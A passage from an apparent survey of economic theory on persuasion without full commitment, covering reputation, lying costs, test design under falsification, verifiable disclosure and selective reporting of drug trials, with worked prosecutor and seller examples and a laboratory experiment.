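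No sender reaches this payoff by following the full-commitment rule in every period. In the equilibria Pei constructs, receivers trust the sender at first. Her reputation for being scrupulous rises each time she admits an unfavourable state and falls each time she lies. After too many lies, receivers trust her less often. A sender with a low cost of lying lies more often than a scrupulous one, so she gradually reveals her type, but slowly enough to keep profiting from receivers' doubt.

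Pei also considers "ethical" senders, whose cost of lying exceeds 1 and who would therefore tell the truth even if receivers believed everything. If the sender can begin with a costless statement about whether she is ethical, then in some equilibria the other senders still get the payoffs in the formula.

If the sender can send only recommendations, the possibility of a very ethical sender can hurt the others. Suppose one possible sender would never lie. Moderately ethical senders could then secure the payoff from full honesty by imitating her, so they would not accept an equilibrium that gave them less. Unethical senders would lose the cover they need for their lies. They can get their full-commitment payoffs only if the highest possible cost of lying is below a certain cutoff.

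Pei calls his main result a proof of concept. It covers a game with two states and two actions, and he considers it intractable to construct such equilibria in more general games.

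## Commitment to a test but not to reporting its result truthfully

In an official report, the sender promises to find out certain things about the state and to pass on what she finds. Others can often check the first promise more easily than the second. A bank's clients may know that it has a research department, but Lyu and Suen (2022) point out in *Information Design in Cheap Talk* that clients often cannot verify whether the bank's investment advice agrees with its research.

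Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025), in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, study a sender who publicly commits to a test, meaning a signal structure, but privately sees its result and can then send any message she likes. In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's game, the sender can rewrite her report only with a known probability. Kreutzkamp and Lou's sender can always lie, but the test she committed to limits what she knows when she does.

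This kind of commitment does not help the prosecutor, who would report "guilty" whatever the test showed. Lyu and Suen note that when the sender's preferences are state-independent, committing to a test allows the same outcomes as cheap talk by a fully informed sender. A sender can benefit from knowing less only if their preferences depend on the state.

### Why a sender may want to know less

In Kreutzkamp and Lou, better information lets the sender say more but also gives her more opportunities to gain by lying, so the receiver has less reason to believe her.

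The uniform-quadratic example, in which the sender wants an action higher than the state by b, shows both effects. At b = 1/4, cheap talk by a fully informed sender conveys no information and leaves the receiver with a loss of about 0.083.

Now suppose she commits to a test that tells her only whether the state is below or above 1/2. If the receiver believes her, he chooses 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high". When the result is "low", she expects a state of 1/4 and would like an action of 1/2. The receiver's two actions are equally far from 1/2, so she has no reason to lie. When the result is "high", she would like an action of 1, and reporting "high" gets her closer to it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. The receiver's loss falls to 1/48, or about 0.021, and the sender's falls from 0.146 to 0.083.

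This equilibrium would fail with a perfect test. If the sender knew that the state was 0.4, she would want an action of 0.65 and would report "high". She would also report "high" in every other state between 1/4 and 1/2. With the coarse test, she cannot tell these states from those below 1/4, where reporting "high" would hurt her.

Zhao (2026), in *Essays on Theories of Information Economics and Industrial Organization*, gives the general condition for this kind of example in a chapter written with Attila Ambrus. Let x be the state the sender expects after one result and x′ the state she expects after another. She wants an action of x + b, and honesty gives her x, which misses by b. Reporting the other result must miss by at least as much, so honest reporting requires

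|x − x′| ≥ 2b

for every pair of results. Only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 can be this far apart, so the test can have only finitely many results. At b = 0.1, it can have at most five.

When b is above 1/4, no test helps, because with a uniform prior the expected states after two results cannot differ by more than 1/2. Blume, Board and Kawamura's noise can still help until b reaches 1/2. But at b = 1/4, the coarse test does much better than the best mediator, who leaves the receiver with a loss of 1/16.

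### When an imperfect test is strictly better

Kreutzkamp and Lou derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the sender to gain strictly from an imperfect test. In Lyu and Suen's model, which has two states and finitely many actions, a sender who commits to a test can reach every outcome that a fully informed sender can reach by cheap talk. But the fully informed sender must also have nothing to gain from using more information than her message conveys. An imperfect test is therefore strictly better exactly when none of the sender's best outcomes under such tests meets this extra constraint.

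The carrier-pigeon game is a case of this kind. The sender's payoffs from actions X, Y and Z are 2, 0 and −1 in state A, and 1, 2 and 0 in state B.

Suppose the sender commits to a test that identifies state A half the time it occurs and is otherwise inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the probability of A is 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the receiver can choose Y, which gives her an expected 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. If she claims that the test identified A, he chooses X, which gives her 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. The payoffs are equal, so she is willing to be honest, and her average payoff is 1.5, as high as under full commitment.

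If she also knew the state, she would claim A whenever it was true, so an inconclusive report would prove that the state was B. The game would then reduce to the original one with reliable messages, where she conveys nothing and gets 1. Although both players prefer X in state A, the test must fail to identify that state half the time.

Lyu and Suen express the honesty condition through the sender's marginal incentive for an action, which is her payoff from it in one state minus her payoff from it in the other. Take a test with a lower and a higher result, where the higher one makes state A more likely. She reports both honestly if and only if

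m(lower) ≤ (U_high − U_low) / (p_high − p_low) ≤ m(higher).

Here m(lower) and m(higher) are her marginal incentives for the actions that follow the two results, and U and p are her expected payoff and the probability of A after each result. For the imperfect test, the marginal incentives are −2 for Y and 1 for X. The fraction in the middle is (2 − 4/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1, so the condition just holds. For a perfect test, the lower action is Z, with a marginal incentive of −1, and the fraction is 2, which exceeds 1, so she would lie.

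No test can support useful communication if the sender and the receiver rank actions in opposite orders by marginal incentive. The used-car seller and her buyers do, so committing to inspect her cars would not help her sell any.

The same condition narrows the search for the best test. If honest reporting works with one test, it also works with a more informative test that leads to the same two actions, and the sender does at least as well. Lyu and Suen show that she needs only two results, each leaving the receiver either certain of the state or indifferent between two actions, so her best payoff can be found in a finite number of steps. A coarser test is useful only when it leads to an action that a perfect test would not, as with Y.

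### Blurring two neighbouring results

Zhao shows that, with many states, dividing them into intervals and telling the sender only which interval contains the true state is not always the best way to limit what she learns. Suppose a hiring committee relies on one member to judge candidates in her field, and she is tempted to describe good candidates as excellent. The committee may do better if her information sometimes makes a mediocre candidate look good. She then thinks less highly of candidates who look good to her, so she is less tempted to describe them as excellent.

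The uniform-quadratic example shows the gain at b = 0.13, where the expected states after different results must be at least 0.26 apart. Four intervals cannot meet this requirement, so the best interval test divides the states into thirds. With four intervals and boundaries at 0.22, 0.5 and 0.78, for example, the expected states are 0.11, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.89, and the two outer gaps are only 0.25. Swapping the two middle results in 1 of every 28 cases moves their expected states to 0.37 and 0.63, which makes all three gaps 0.26.

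| What the test tells the sender | Actions the receiver takes | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.12, 0.62 | 0.0377 |
| Which third contains the state | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.0093 |
| Which of four intervals, with the middle two blurred | 0.11, 0.37, 0.63, 0.89 | 0.0069 |

This kind of test is called bi-pooling. It divides the states into intervals, and each interval produces either one result or two overlapping ones. Zhao proves that with quadratic losses the best test always has this form. The lowest and highest intervals each produce a single result.

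Kreutzkamp and Lou find that a bi-pooling test can be optimal whenever preferences are linear, meaning that the payoffs from any given action change linearly with the state, so only the expected state matters for decisions. If preferences are also convex, the best test must be bi-pooling. *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Cheap-Talk Games (2023)* adds a cost of acquiring information and finds that a mixture of two bi-pooling tests solves the problem when only the expected state matters.

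### When lying has a price

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) adds a cost of lying to a cheap-talk game with a fully informed sender. The sender wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is, and larger lies cost her more. In equilibrium she exaggerates and he discounts what she says. In the highest states she runs out of higher claims to make, so these states share messages, and the receiver cannot always learn the exact state, however costly lying is. As the cost rises from zero, the outcome moves from that of cheap talk towards that of verifiable messages.

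*Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) combines such costs with commitment to a test. The sender publicly designs the test, privately sees the result and then sends a message whose cost depends on the result. Everyone knows these costs, whereas in Pei's repeated game only the sender knows the cost of lying.

Suppose the prosecutor loses a fraction c of the value of a conviction if she misreports the test result, and nothing if she reports it truthfully. If c is at least 1, she never gains by lying, and her full-commitment test wins 60 convictions out of 100. If c is lower, the judge can keep her honest by convicting with probability c after a "guilty" report. He is willing to do this because his posterior is exactly 0.5. She then wins 60c convictions out of 100. She can do no better, because the judge always acquits after at least one of her messages, and if another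 message led to conviction with probability above c, she would falsely send that one instead.

Her best payoff therefore falls steadily to zero as the penalty for lying shrinks. It does not drop suddenly, as it does when she has a known probability of being able to rewrite reports without penalty. At c = 0.5 she wins 30 convictions.

A sender may also pay to be believed when she is telling the truth. Suppose the prosecutor can buy a signed expert statement, which costs her a tenth of the value of a conviction if the test result is "guilty" and the full value if it is "innocent". The judge can safely convict whenever he sees the statement, because she gains nothing by buying one after "innocent". She wins 60 convictions but spends the equivalent of 6 convictions on statements. Nguyen and Tan measure the sender's lack of commitment by how much she has to spend on communication to sustain the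 beliefs she wants.

They give sufficient conditions for the sender to reveal everything she learned from the test, and many common communication games meet them. Under these conditions, the value of persuasion is the sender's highest payoff among equilibria in which she reveals the full result. The receiver may still be unsure of the state, because the sender chose how much the test would tell her.

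### Charging for misleading averages

A cost can also depend on how accurate a message is on average. *Costly Miscalibration* (2021), by Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya, studies a platform that sends probability forecasts to a customer, who acts without seeing how the platform produces them. The platform incurs a cost that depends on the gap between the probabilities in a forecast and how often the outcomes actually occur when the platform issues that forecast.

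Suppose the prosecutor gives 60 defendants a forecast of "50 percent likely to be guilty", and 30 of them are guilty. The forecast is accurate on average, so she incurs no penalty. If she gives the same forecast to one more innocent defendant, it implies 30.5 guilty defendants, but there are still only 30. Let λ be the penalty, measured in convictions, for overstating the number of guilty defendants by one. The extra defendant wins her one conviction but adds a penalty of λ/2, so a λ of 2 or more deters her.

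Guo and Shmaya show that when the cost is high enough, the platform can get its full-commitment payoff in equilibrium. Its full-commitment strategy is then also the only one consistent with repeated reasoning about what rational players would do as the game unfolds, so the result does not depend on choosing a favourable equilibrium. When the cost is low, the platform uses more distinct forecasts and the customer responds less to them. With no cost, the forecasts are cheap talk.

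### Tampering with what goes into the test

Even when nobody can alter a test's result, the person being tested may be able to alter what the test measures. A student can memorise answers, and a manufacturer can tune a car for an emissions test. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta analyse this problem in *Test Design under Falsification* (2022). The test designer moves first and acts in the receiver's interest. An agent who wants approval can then secretly make the state look different, at a cost. The receiver sees the test result and approves or rejects.

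Suppose an applicant's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the receiver wants to approve only applicants with quality of at least 0.5. Approval adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and raising apparent quality by d subtracts 2d. If the pass mark is 0.5, every applicant can reach it without a net loss. If the pass mark is 1, only applicants with quality of at least 0.5 can. The stricter test sorts them perfectly, although nearly everyone who passes has inflated their apparent quality.

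If falsification costs only 1.25d, applicants with a quality as low as 0.2 will falsify to reach a pass mark of 1, so 30 percent of all applicants pass when they should not. The designer can reduce this share by also passing a random 37.5 percent of those who score below the mark. Falsifying then raises an applicant's chance of approval by only 62.5 percentage points, which is worth the cost only to those with a quality of at least 0.5. The test now wrongly passes about 19 percent of all applicants.

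Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the receiver's best tests set a stricter standard than the receiver wants and give substandard applicants some chance of approval to keep them from falsifying. Acceptable applicants do falsify, which helps the receiver tell them apart from the rest. No test is informative if falsification is free, because every applicant can then imitate the best. If falsification is costly enough, the receiver can get the decisions he would make if he saw the state himself.

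### A secret test with limits on what the sender can claim

*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) reverses the commitment assumptions in Kreutzkamp and Lou's model. The sender chooses her test in secret, so she can't commit to what she will learn, but each belief the test might leave her with has a fixed set of messages she can send. There are two states, learning is free, and the sender is never worse off when the receiver thinks the good state is more likely.

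In Escudé's example, the prior probability of the good state is 1/4. The sender gets 0 if the receiver's belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is from 0.4 up to 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or higher. She can always stay silent, and she can send the message "good" only if her own belief is at least 0.5.

With full commitment, the sender would choose a test that leaves a belief of either 0 or 0.8. If the receiver expected this test and trusted "good", she would secretly switch to one that leaves 0 or 0.5, so that she could send "good" in half of all cases instead of 5/16. The receiver anticipates this and takes "good" to mean a belief of 0.5, the lowest belief that permits this message. She then cannot weaken the message further, so she chooses the test with beliefs of 0 and 0.5 and gets an average payoff of 0.5.

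Escudé proves that the receiver also learns everything the sender has learned in every equilibrium in which her payoff varies with what she says. She sends each message only at the lowest belief that permits it, and he interprets it just as sceptically. All equilibria take this form if some message would give her a higher payoff than she gets at the prior, even if the receiver interpreted it as sceptically as possible. If she has no such message, she can do no better than learn nothing.

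| What the sender can prove in the example | Beliefs her test leaves | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 0 |
| That her belief is at least 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 |
| That her belief is at least 0.5, or at least 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Exactly what her belief is | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Only that the state is certainly good | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

Escudé treats a sender's ability to prove more as a form of commitment power. The relevant beliefs are those at which the sender has a message she could not send at any lower belief. If she can already prove news better than the prior, adding beliefs to this set never lowers her payoff. A change that removes beliefs from the set hurts her for some preferences and priors.

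If the sender cannot yet prove such news, being able to prove more may hurt her. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and she gets 2 if the receiver's belief is from 0.4 up to 0.8, 3 if it is higher, and 0 if it is lower. If she can prove nothing, she learns nothing and gets 2. Once she can prove a belief of at least 0.9, the receiver expects her to look for that proof and treats silence as a sign that she failed to find it. She ends up choosing a test that moves the receiver's belief to either 0 or 0.9, and her average payoff falls to 5/3. She would rather promise not to investigate, but nobody could check that she kept the promise.

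The best environments for the sender are those where, at every belief, she has a message she could not send at any lower belief. She then gets her full-commitment payoff whatever her prior and preferences. The rules need not force her to disclose anything, because the receiver assumes that a silent sender has the worst news she could be hiding.

The receiver does best in environments where the sender can prove good news only when it is conclusive. Since partial evidence doesn't help her, the sender learns the state exactly and reveals it, unless she already gets her highest payoff at the prior. If the judge accepted only conclusive proof of guilt, the prosecutor would win 30 convictions instead of 60, and the judge would decide all 100 cases correctly. If the prosecutor could also prove intermediate beliefs, she could go back to the test that leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly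 0.5.

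## Senders who can hide findings but not forge them

A drug company that would never fake a trial may still leave a disappointing one out of its application. Its messages are verifiable, meaning that it can withhold information but can send only true messages. Verifiable messages can substitute for commitment in many persuasion problems, including a version of the prosecutor's. Whether they do depends on how finely the sender can describe the state and on what the receiver thinks the sender might be hiding.

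### Why silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know that the seller has counted the apples. She may say as little as she likes, but she may not lie. If she says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If she says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. She therefore does best to state the true number, however low it is. Economists call this unravelling.

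*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves that, in equilibrium, a buyer who can choose any quantity learns everything that matters to him from a seller who can hide findings but not forge them. The seller can always report everything she knows, so she never sends a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low, and because they must be right on average, they are never too high either.

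The argument holds only if disclosure is free, since otherwise a seller with a poor product will not pay to reveal its quality. The buyer must also know that the seller is informed. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence no longer proves the seller is hiding bad news if the seller might have nothing to show. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists the failure of either condition as a standard reason for incomplete unravelling. Milgrom adds that the buyer in his model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but does not develop, a model in which the buyer cannot verify how much data the seller has.

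People do not always reason this far. In a laboratory test by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, according to the abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*.

Unravelling also requires a receiver who responds to every small improvement in his belief. A judge who can only convict or acquit does not respond this way, so the prosecutor can withhold information.

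### A prosecutor who can prove what she says

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can prove it, but has not committed in advance to what she will reveal. If guilt and innocence are the only two states, she proves guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, the judge acquits everyone else, and she wins 30 convictions out of 100. To win 60, she would have to be vague about 3/7 of the innocent defendants and admit that the others were innocent. She has no reason to admit this, since she could be vague about them too.

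The prosecutor can do better if the evidence varies more finely from case to case. Suppose the evidence in each case has a score from 0 to 1, all scores are equally likely, and the defendant is guilty if the score is above 0.7. The prosecutor can prove any true statement about the score. She says "at least 0.4" whenever that is true. The statement is true in 60 of every 100 cases, and the defendant is guilty in 30 of those 60, so the judge is willing to convict. She wins 60 convictions, as many as under full commitment.

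She cannot make the same statement when the score is 0.35, because it would be false. She could say "at least 0.3" instead, but the judge can respond to any unexpected statement by assuming the lowest score consistent with it, and he would acquit. When the score is 0.9, she could prove guilt, but she would gain nothing because she wins the conviction anyway.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give the general result for a sender with state-independent preferences and a receiver with finitely many actions. She can get her full-commitment payoff if and only if some full-commitment outcome meets two conditions:

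1. It is deterministic, so that each state always leads to the same action.
2. In every state, it gives her at least her complete-information payoff, which is what she would get if the receiver knew the state.

The second condition is necessary because the sender can always prove the state. Together the two conditions are sufficient because she can announce which group of states contains the true one, and she cannot truthfully name any other group. If she says anything unexpected, the receiver assumes the worst state consistent with her statement.

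A deterministic full-commitment outcome always exists if the set of states is rich. This means that the state can be any point in an interval, or in a similar set in more dimensions, and that no single point has positive probability. Fine details of the state then replace randomness, as surnames did for the school. Only the second condition then needs checking, and with two actions some full-commitment outcome always meets it. Titova and Zhang also show that when there are few states, a random label, such as a case number, can supply the missing detail, provided the sender can prove statements about the label.

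### When the best types would rather speak up

With three actions, the second condition can fail. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022) study a seller whose product quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on if he expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if he expects at least 1/2 but less than 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 from selling the product with the add-on and p from selling the product alone.

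| p | Qualities sold alone under full commitment | Qualities sold as a bundle under full commitment | Full-commitment profit | Best profit with verifiable messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.25 to 0.31, and above 0.69 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.17, and above 0.83 | 0.613 | 0.609 |

In both rows the seller pools some poor products with the best ones, which lowers the expected quality of the bundle to exactly 3/4. When p is 0.5, no seller wants to depart from the rule. A seller who is supposed to sell the product alone has a product of quality at most 0.69, so proving that quality would not sell the bundle.

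When p is 0.6, the rule requires sellers with quality from 0.75 to 0.83 to sell the product alone. Those sellers could prove their quality and earn 1 instead of 0.6, so they would not follow the rule. In the best equilibrium, every seller with quality above 0.75 must sell the bundle, which lowers average profit slightly. The seller can still earn the full-commitment profit when p is at most about 0.55.

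Sometimes the sender never gains by revealing the state, even though her preferences depend on it. For example, a customer who proves to a monopolist exactly what a product is worth to him will pay that much. For such settings, *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives conditions under which verifiable messages can achieve virtually every pair of payoffs that commitment can.

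### An unknown number of experiments

These senders know the state from the start, but in Arieli and Stewart's model the sender knows only the prior and has to run experiments to learn more. The number she can run is random, and only she learns it. She designs the experiments as she likes, sees the outcomes, and discloses whichever ones she chooses. The receiver sees the disclosed outcomes and the design of the experiments that produced them, but does not know what else she tried.

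Suppose the prosecutor can run either one test or two, each with probability 1/2. If she used the full-commitment test, which reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, she could repeat it after an "innocent" result and show only a "guilty" result. Too many innocent defendants would then have a "guilty" result, and the judge would stop convicting.

She can correct for this with a stricter test. Let t be the probability that one test clears an innocent defendant. An innocent defendant escapes a "guilty" report only if every test clears him, and under full commitment this should happen with probability 4/7. So t must satisfy

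½t + ½t² = 4/7,

which gives t ≈ 0.68. Each test therefore reports only 32 percent of the innocent as guilty. Of the 35 innocent defendants whom she can test once, about 11 get a "guilty" result, and of the 35 whom she can test twice, about 19 do. The total is 30, as under full commitment. Taken at face value, a "guilty" result would mean a 57 percent chance of guilt. The judge allows for the results he may not have seen and arrives at 50 percent, which is just enough to convict.

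Arieli and Stewart choose the experiment so that the best of several outcomes has the same distribution as a single outcome would under full commitment. The method works for any distribution of the number of experiments, as long as the sender can always run at least one. With more than two actions, she shows the outcome that leads to the action she likes best.

### The punishing action

The receiver also has to discourage the sender from showing something else, such as two results or the outcome of a different test. Arieli and Stewart's condition is that he has a punishing action. This is an action, possibly random, that is optimal for him at some belief and that the sender does not prefer, in any state, to any action in the full-commitment outcome. If he responds to every unexpected disclosure with this action, she has no reason to make one. For the prosecutor, the punishing action is acquittal.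 If the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, a punishing action always exists, because her least preferred action in the full-commitment outcome qualifies.

If a sender's preferences depend on the state, she may use one experiment to learn the state secretly and then decide which of the other experiments' outcomes to show. Arieli and Stewart prove that she can still get her full-commitment payoff if a punishing action exists, although the experiment she discloses can look very strange.

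In one example, two states are equally likely. The sender wants the receiver to lean towards the true state but not too firmly, because he takes an extreme action that she dislikes if he is more than 2/3 sure. She can run three experiments. She uses one to learn the state and the other two to run the same test twice. Each run points to the wrong state 57.7 percent of the time, but she shows a correct result whenever she has one. The chance that at least one of the two is correct is 1 − 0.577², or 2/3. The receiver is therefore right to lean towards the state her result points to, even though that result taken alone would be evidence for the opposite state.

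The result can fail when no action punishes the sender in every state. Suppose the receiver has two actions, and the sender prefers the first in state A and the second in state B. In Arieli and Stewart's example, silence has to lead to the first action, because otherwise a sender who was sure of state B would hide her findings to get the second. But then a sender with a spare experiment can use it to learn the state and stay silent in state A. If she is equally likely to have one experiment or two, this makes the full-commitment outcome impossible when commitment is worth only a little to her.

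The prosecutor cannot get her full-commitment payoff if there is any chance that she can run no experiments, but the leader in the central bank example can still get hers if the chance is small enough. Arieli and Stewart show that, for a sender with state-independent preferences, this chance can be no higher than the probability of her least preferred action in the full-commitment outcome, taken in the state where that action is least likely. The leader's limit is 1/4 because her best report returns "medium" in a quarter of good economies.

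### A public experiment followed by secret ones

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to a first experiment, whose outcome everyone sees. She may then secretly run more experiments, up to a limit only she knows, and choose which of their outcomes to disclose. Her preferences do not depend on the state.

If the receiver knows the limit on how many further experiments the sender can run, the sender gets her full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If the limit is three, for example, she can run three uninformative experiments and disclose them all, which proves she has hidden nothing.

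If the receiver does not know the sender's limit, the outcome in Dai and colleagues' analysis depends on whether the sender could gain by proving the true state at any of the beliefs that the best full-commitment experiment would induce. The prosecutor could not, because she already wins a conviction at a belief of 0.5 and has nothing favourable to prove at a belief of 0. When the sender cannot gain this way, and higher states make the receiver more inclined to take the actions she prefers, some equilibrium gives her the full-commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about her limit.

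If 20 economies out of 100 are good, the leader's full-commitment payoff is 0.8, from small investments in 80 cases at a belief of 1/4. A leader with a spare study could gain by using it to find out whether the economy was good and publishing it only if it was, because the firm would then make a large investment in good economies. Once the firm expects this, it takes the absence of a second study as bad news, and its belief falls below 1/4.

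The leader's loss can be substantial. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she can run one further study. By a formula that Dai and colleagues derive, the most she can get in any equilibrium is then 0.64, compared with 0.8 under full commitment and 0.4 if she revealed everything. She can reach 0.64 as follows:

1. Her public report returns "promising" for all 20 good economies and 28 of the bad ones.
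2. When she can run a second study, it returns "strong" in the 12 good economies it covers and in 4 bad ones. She publishes only "strong" results, and the firm makes a large investment in all 16 cases.
3. The remaining "promising" cases are 8 good economies and 24 bad ones, so the firm's belief is 1/4 and it makes a small investment in all 32.

Her loss is greatest at this 60 percent and disappears as the firm becomes sure that she can or cannot run a second study. More generally, Dai and colleagues prove that if one limit is almost certain, some equilibrium gives the sender almost her full-commitment payoff.

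A sender who could gain by proving the state can sometimes still do as well as under full commitment. Suppose good and bad economies are equally likely. Out of 200 cases, the leader wants the firm to hear "high" for 75 good economies and 25 bad ones, but she could gain by proving a good economy after "medium". If the chance of a second study is exactly 3/4, she can make her public report uninformative and have the second study return "high" for all 75 good economies it covers and 25 of the 75 bad ones. She shows nothing in the other 100 cases, which leaves the firm with a belief of 1/4 that the economy is good. Her payoff is 3/2, the same as under full commitment. Dai and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind in a similar example.

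When the receiver considers many limits on the number of experiments about equally likely, the sender's payoff stays below the full-commitment level by some minimum amount in every equilibrium. A sender who can run one more experiment than another can copy everything the other does, then use the spare experiment to learn the state and disclose it when that helps her. If the outcome were close to the full-commitment one, each extra experiment would often raise her payoff by at least some fixed amount. With enough possible limits, these gains would push her payoff above the highest one available, which is impossible.

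The prosecutor may win fewer than 60 convictions. If the judge thinks every limit, however high, has some chance of being the true one, there is also an equilibrium in which the prosecutor reveals everything and wins only 30. However many results she shows, he can suspect that she has hidden one that proves innocence.

### What the receiver may believe about a surprise

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem gives the leader her full 0.8 when she can run one experiment or two, because her preferences do not depend on the state. Dai and colleagues conclude that she can get less. The public first experiment does not explain the difference. They point out that their negative results also hold without one, provided the sender can run at least one experiment. In their January 2026 draft, they show that it also makes no difference whether she learns her limit before or after choosing the first experiment.

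The papers differ in what they allow the receiver to believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets him believe anything. If the leader publishes an unexpected study that proves the economy is good, the firm may respond as if the economy were bad and invest nothing. This threat keeps her from running such a study. Dai and colleagues require the firm to rule out any state that contradicts the evidence, so it has to make a large investment when it sees the proof.

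The stricter requirement is more plausible when evidence is conclusive, since a firm has no good reason to disbelieve a proof. Arieli and Stewart defend the freer one by arguing that an unexpected study may change the receiver's view of how many experiments the sender ran, and so of what she is hiding. That argument can justify distrusting strong evidence, but not proof. They note that if every experiment had to leave every state possible, ruling out states would add nothing to their theorem.

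In the November 2026 version of their paper, Arieli and Stewart also adopt this restriction on beliefs. For each set of states that the evidence might leave possible, the receiver then needs a punishment that is optimal for him at some belief within that set. If this condition holds, the sender still gets her full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium. With state-independent preferences and a unique best experiment, the condition amounts to Dai and colleagues' test of whether the sender could gain by proving the state. The prosecutor meets the condition, but the leader does not.

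The two papers' solutions still differ in the test the prosecutor uses. Dai and colleagues' prosecutor can use the full-commitment test as her public experiment and then stop, but Arieli and Stewart's has to use a stricter test because the judge sees only what she has selected.

### Trials after a drug is approved

Dai and colleagues have drug companies in mind. A company must report the trials it registers in advance, so these resemble the public first experiment. After approval, the company can run Phase 4 trials to see how the drug performs in ordinary use. It does not register these in advance, and it may delay or conceal the results even though the law requires it to report them. Dai and colleagues cite Merck, which delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK, which according to legal filings concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could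 cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

They also cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline. Until a late result appears, a doctor cannot tell whether it is only delayed or being hidden.

In the model, how much this suspicion hurts the company depends on the doctor's options. If he can only prescribe the drug or not, the company is in the prosecutor's position, and in some equilibrium it does as well as it would with full commitment. Suppose instead that he can also keep the drug as a last resort, and that the registered trials justify only that use. The company would then gain by publishing a later trial that proved the drug deserved wider use. A doctor who sees no such trial may suspect that the company ran one and hid a bad result, and he may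 stop prescribing the drug altogether. The company would do better if doctors knew how many trials it could run, because it could then publish that many and show that none was missing.

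## Laboratory evidence on partial commitment

Fréchette and colleagues had students at New York University play a version of the prosecutor's game for money. They varied the sender's credibility and, separately, whether she could send a false message. The theory predicts that credibility has one effect when she can send a false message and the opposite effect when she can't. This makes the test more demanding, because a general tendency to be honest or careless would shift the results in the same direction in both cases.

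### An urn with three balls

Chance draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses the colour and earns $2 if he is right. The sender earns $2 whenever he guesses red. She is therefore in the prosecutor's position, with a prior of 1/3 that the ball is red and a receiver who should guess red only at a posterior of 0.5 or more. Each round has three stages:

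1. The sender sets the official report with two sliders, one for each colour, which fix the probabilities of three messages: "red", "blue" and a blank.
2. She learns the colour and can secretly change the probabilities for that colour.
3. The receiver sees the official report but not the revision, and states what he would guess after each possible message.

The message then comes from the official report with probability χ and otherwise from the revision. The sender in Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's game learns whether she can interfere before she acts, but the sender in the experiment revises every time, before a random draw determines whether the revision counts. Her incentives are the same in both games, and the experiment also shows what one person does with and without commitment in the same round.

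Credibility was 0.2, 0.8 or 1. In half of the treatments, the sender could send any message in either state. In the other half, messages were verifiable. The software let her send "red" only for a red ball and "blue" only for a blue one, but she could always leave the message blank. The experiment had six treatments, 24 sessions and 384 subjects. Each subject played 25 rounds of one treatment in a fixed role, with a randomly chosen partner and full feedback in each round. The main results use the last ten rounds, when subjects had some experience.

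### Why verifiable messages reverse the prediction

With 90 draws, 30 red and 60 blue, the threshold formula gives a required credibility of 1/2 if the sender can send false messages. Above that threshold, the receiver guesses red for all 30 red balls and for 30 of the blue ones, and below it he always guesses blue. The official report is "red" for half of the blue balls when credibility is 1, and for 3/8 of them when it is 0.8.

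If messages are verifiable, an unbound sender gets only 30 red guesses, one for each red ball, because of unravelling. With full commitment she can get 60 by hiding good news. In her official report, she leaves the message blank for all 30 red balls and 30 of the blue ones, and discloses that the other 30 are blue. After a blank message the two colours are equally likely, so the receiver is willing to guess red. Verifiability therefore does not change the outcome when the sender is fully bound.

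With partial commitment, the sender is tempted to undo this report by showing a red ball and leaving the message blank for a blue one. Both changes make a blank less convincing. At a credibility of 0.8, the official report covers 24 red balls and 48 blue ones, and the revisions add 12 blank messages for blue balls. To keep the colours balanced after a blank, the official report can leave the message blank for only 12 of its 48 blue balls. At a credibility of 2/3, it can do so for none. Below 2/3, a blank no longer persuades anyone, and the sender does best to let the receiver learn every ball's colour. More credibility should therefore reduce the information the receiver gets when messages are verifiable and increase it when they can be false.

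The figure of 2/3 depends on how the sender breaks ties. When a blank already leads to a red guess, she gains nothing by showing a red ball. Fréchette and colleagues assume that an indifferent sender says "red" when the ball is red, and in the experiment the median sender did so with certainty when revising. Without this assumption, other equilibria exist. *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) describes one in which a sender with a credibility of only 0.6 always revises to a blank and gets as many red guesses as with full commitment.

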